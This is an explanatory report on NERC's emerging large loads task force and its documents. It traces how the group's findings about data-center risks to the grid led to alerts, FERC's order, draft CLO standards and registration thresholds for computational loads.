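The task force's work plan listed three documents, and the group had finished all of them by May 2026. The target quarters below come from NERC's copy of the plan.

| Document | Target | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper on characteristics and risks | Q2 2025 | Ready for a task force vote on June 18, 2025 | Published July 2025 |
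| White paper on gaps in practices, requirements and standards | Q4 2025 | In revision by July 2025 | Committee approval March 11, 2026 |
| Reliability guideline on reducing the risks | Q2 2026 | Open for comment from November 3, 2025 | Published early May 2026 |

The first paper came out a few weeks late at most. The second, the gap paper, was about ten weeks late, or more than eight months late if measured against the target of the second quarter of 2025 in the kickoff meeting slides. The guideline was on time, although the day the committee approved it is unclear.

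NERC posted the draft guideline four months before the committee approved the gap paper, so work on these last two documents overlapped. The overlap kept the guideline on schedule, and the group still had about eight weeks after the March approval to reconcile the two. The draft guideline received more than 800 comments in 45 days, roughly as many as both white papers combined. NERC released the totals, but it is unclear which findings the comments disputed or how the group answered them.

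### How the first paper ranked the risks

In *Characteristics and Risks of Emerging Large Loads*, the paper that Eubanks attached to her testimony, the task force sorted 17 risks into three levels of priority. Six were high:

- too few power plants to meet demand;
- too little reserve to balance sudden changes;
- loads that fail to ride through a fault;
- unstable voltage;
- generators that fall out of step with one another;
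- oscillations, meaning repeated swings in power.

The paper rates frequency stability, demand forecasting and cyber security as medium risks, and flicker, distortion of the current and restarting the grid after a blackout as low. Under NERC's framework for new risks, experts should weigh impact, likelihood, exposure, scope and duration. The paper's tables give no scores for these factors, so a reader cannot check why one risk ranks above another.

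The evidence for the six high risks was uneven. For reserves, the task force had measurements. One North American data center's load fell from about 450 MW to 40 MW in 36 seconds, stayed near 7 MW for about four hours, and then returned to 450 MW within minutes. Conventional generators cannot change their output that fast. The load losses in Virginia and Texas showed that the ride-through problem was real.

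The paper's only evidence of generators falling out of step is a simulation. Generators speed up during a fault, and customers' demand then slows them down again. If large loads disconnect during the fault, less demand is left to slow the generators, and a generator may have to shut down to avoid serious damage. In the simulation, several generators fell out of step within seconds of a nearby data center disconnecting.

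The main example of a far-reaching oscillation began in 2019 at a steam turbine in Florida, whose output swung by 200 MW every four seconds. The swings matched a natural frequency of the eastern grid, so they spread as far as New England, where they reached 50 MW. They lasted 18 minutes and caused no reported damage. Although the source was a generator and not a large load, the task force was concerned that a data center could have the same effect if its demand cycled at the same rate. Data centers had already caused smaller oscillations, including one in the Midwest in 2023.

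The paper ends with six recommendations, all addressed to NERC's own groups rather than to utilities or data center companies. The task force gave itself three of them, which were to write the gap paper, write the guideline, and develop a way to classify large loads. It asked the Load Modeling Working Group for models of each type of load and the System Protection and Control Working Group for a study of effects on protective equipment. It asked two groups that assess energy supply to find ways of judging whether there would be enough generation. NERC thanks data center developers, owners and operators among the experts who worked on the paper.

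### What the second paper found missing

The second paper, NERC's *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026), concluded that the existing standards were inadequate for the new loads. NERC had developed them when most large customers behaved differently. Three examples show the kinds of gap the group found:

- **PRC-024 and PRC-029** deal with the voltage and frequency disturbances that generators must ride through. Neither applies to loads.
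- **BAL-003** makes each company that balances supply and demand report the largest loss of generation it could plausibly suffer. NERC uses these reports to work out how much automatic response the grid needs. Nobody has to report the largest plausible loss of load.
- **FAC-002** makes planners study a new load before it connects, and again after a "qualified change". A data center can alter its behavior by changing software settings, and the planner's definition may not count that as a qualified change. The standard also has no check that the finished site matches the design that planners studied.

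Another gap was in utilities' practices more than in any one standard. Utilities historically had no need to share their fault-clearing equipment settings with the engineers who program a data center's backup power, so the two systems worked independently, as they did in Virginia in 2024.

The group did not propose amending every standard with a gap. It suggested that accurate models and enforced ride-through requirements could reduce the need to change the BAL standards. It also said some gaps might have narrowed since it began drafting, because ERCOT, Dominion Energy and the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central states, were developing their own ride-through requirements.

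The second paper also rated the risks again, this time with separate ratings for impact and likelihood. For each one the group asked whether companies already on NERC's register could deal with it adequately. Several ratings moved:

| Risk | Priority, July 2025 | Impact / likelihood, March 2026 | Can registered companies handle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough power plants | High | High / high | Yes |
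| Balancing and reserves | High | High / high | No |
| Voltage stability | High | High / high | No |
| Generators staying in step | High | Moderate / moderate | No |
| Oscillations | High | High / moderate | No |
| Short-term demand forecasts | Medium | High / high | No |
| Enough transmission lines | Medium | High / high | No |
| Frequency stability, Texas | Medium | High / high | No |
| Frequency stability, eastern and western grids | Medium | High / low | No |

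Rating frequency stability separately for each grid was an improvement, because the same loss of load changes frequency much more in Texas than in the east. The group also rated Québec separately. The largest data center there draws roughly 30 MW, and the hydroelectric system normally keeps 1,000 MW of regulation available in either direction, so the group thought existing companies could manage the risk. The likelihood ratings are the contributors' professional judgment, not calculated probabilities.

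The last column matters most for what followed. Under the FAC-001 standard, a transmission owner can already put ride-through or modeling rules into its connection requirements. But utilities generally cannot fine a customer for poor performance, and their requirements differ from place to place. The group therefore assumed that serious risks called for NERC standards that applied to the load or its supplier, which would probably mean registering a new kind of company. It acknowledged that its opinion might change if connection requirements proved better at closing some gaps.

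The group did not apply this reasoning consistently. It rated planners' lack of knowledge about how loads ride through faults as high in impact and likelihood, yet concluded that transmission owners could fix it by requiring tests and validated models before connection. For voltage stability, it held that only a stronger mechanism could secure the same kind of modeling data. The case for registration is more convincing for a load's behavior after it connects. A utility can refuse to connect a site that withholds its data, but it has less leverage over a running data center that disconnects during a fault.

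The first of the paper's 11 recommendations is for NERC to pursue registration of one or more new types of company. The paper also recommends submitting requests for new standards. It recommends that utilities update their studies and connection requirements, and that state and federal regulators consider whether to require more. The group also looked at bringing back load-serving entities, which NERC had removed from its register about ten years earlier.

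### What the guideline advises

NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) was the third deliverable. The law firm Morgan Lewis summarized it in *What NERC's Emerging Large Load Guidance Means for Electric Utilities* (2026). The guideline recommends clear triggers for restudying a site when its design or operation changes materially, which addresses the weakness in FAC-002. Morgan Lewis expected utilities to revisit their planning models and study assumptions because of the guideline.

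The guideline recommends a more robust process for commissioning, the period when a new site first takes power. For sites already running, it recommends real-time monitoring, short-term demand forecasts, named operating contacts, coordination of planned outages and a review after each incident. It also covers reserves, oscillations, and voltage and frequency stability, the areas where ramping and ride-through cause problems.

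The gap paper shows why the contacts matter. After data centers disconnect, an operator may shut down generators to bring frequency back down. If the data centers then reconnect without warning, demand jumps while those generators are off, and frequency falls. An operator who knows when the load will return can keep the generators running. The paper also called for limits on how fast a load may ramp, worked out with the company that balances the local grid.

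The guideline addresses load developers, owners, operators and equipment makers as well as registered companies. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) calls this a significant shift. The shift was smaller than that suggests, because both white papers had already listed developers, owners and operators among their intended readers. Still, the people who choose a data center's backup settings now had recommendations to follow. MRO's *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations* calls the guideline an interim measure while NERC updates its binding standards.

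### From advice to obligation

NERC began acting on the task force's findings before the guideline was ready. On September 9, 2025, two months after the first white paper, it issued a Level 2 alert, which it uses to recommend practices to registered companies and ask what they are doing. Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation* gives January 28, 2026 as the deadline for answers. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, NERC said its report on the answers underscored the need for new registration criteria, updated standards and, in the meantime, a stronger alert.

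The stronger alert, at Level 3, followed on May 4, 2026. It was only the third in NERC's history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). It set out seven "essential actions" for registered companies:

1. develop modeling requirements for computational loads;
2. complete system studies and planning improvements;
3. update the definition of a qualified change;
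4. establish a commissioning process;
5. improve and coordinate protection settings;
6. install recorders that capture faults;
7. set up direct communication between people at the grid operator and the load.

Each of the seven "essential" actions corresponds to a gap described in the second white paper, so utilities received the group's analysis as specific instructions within two months of its approval. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that companies had to answer 33 questions by August 3 but faced no penalty for leaving the "essential" actions undone. Data centers were still unregistered and did not have to answer.

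NERC was also speeding up its work on binding rules. The gap paper cited an example timeline with new registration criteria in early 2027 and standards later that year. But on March 20, 2026, nine days after the committee approved the paper, NERC told FERC that it would file the criteria and a first set of standards by December 31, 2026.

On July 16, FERC ordered NERC to meet that date. In *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), FERC agreed that the need was urgent and wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines." It directed NERC to file the first standards by the end of the year and said it expected the registration criteria by the same date. A plan for a second phase is due by March 1, 2027. FERC left the technical content to NERC.

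In August, NERC (2026) put five draft standards out for comment. Three were new:

- CLO-001, on connecting loads, studying them and supplying modeling data;
- CLO-002, on operating data and communications;
- CLO-003, on coordinating protection settings and recording disturbances.

The other two were revisions to FAC-001 and FAC-002, both of which the gap paper had criticized. The comment period was 30 days, although NERC had planned 45.

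None of the five titles mentions ride-through, which the task force ranked as a high priority in 2025. Coordinated settings might keep some data centers connected during a fault, and recorders would show which ones disconnected, but neither would require data centers to stay connected. Texas RE reports that the working group is drafting a request for a ride-through standard.

By October 15, 2026, the standards had passed their final ballot but still needed approval from NERC's Board and federal regulators. The Board was due to vote in December, but *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November. Since the Board approves standards before NERC files them, it presumably voted early, but the date is unclear.

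### Which sites would have to register

NERC's first draft of the registration criteria, from April 2026, covered computational loads of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kilovolts (kV) or more. The draft definition of a computational load is demand from information technology equipment, such as servers, storage and networking hardware (NYSRC, *Recent NERC Action on Large Load Report*, 2026). On August 19, NERC raised both thresholds and replaced the single "Computational Load Entity" with separate registrations for owners and operators, according to *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026) by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber. The version balloted in October sets the thresholds at 50 MW and 100 kV, Walton reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026).

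Three sites, all connected at 138 kV, show the effect of the changes:

| Site | April draft (20 MW, 60 kV) | October version (50 MW, 100 kV) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 MW data center | Covered | Covered |
| 60 MW electrolyzer plant | Not covered | Not covered |
| 30 MW data center | Covered | Not covered |

The electrolyzer plant meets the size and voltage thresholds in both versions but falls outside them because it uses its power to split water, not to run servers. The 60 MW data center could become a borderline case if NERC counted only the computing equipment's demand, not cooling and lighting. Industry experts told the task force that computing equipment accounts for 60% to 95% of a data center's demand, which would be 36 to 57 MW at this site.

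The gap paper compares three ways to bring data centers and cryptocurrency mines onto the register: register all large loads, register those that draw their power through electronics, or register those with a significant amount of computing equipment. The first two would also take in other kinds of large load, which is the main reason the paper gives for covering only computational loads. The second would probably have included the electrolyzer plant, which runs mostly on power electronics. FERC likewise acted because computational loads had caused or worsened grid disturbances and because demand from data centers was growing. Covering only computational loads fits the record of incidents, but it leaves hydrogen plants under voluntary guidance even though they may share the electrical weakness.

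NERC's reason for the higher thresholds is unclear. A 50 MW threshold fits the first paper's remark that many in the sector would choose 50 or 75 MW, and it also means fewer companies to register and oversee.

In the Virginia event of July 2024, the data centers involved dropped an average of 26 MW each, and at most 31 of the 60 or so can have dropped 50 MW or more. Some may have kept part of their load on the grid, so their full load could be larger. Even so, a 50 MW threshold would probably leave many of these sites unregistered, while a 20 MW threshold would have covered more of them.
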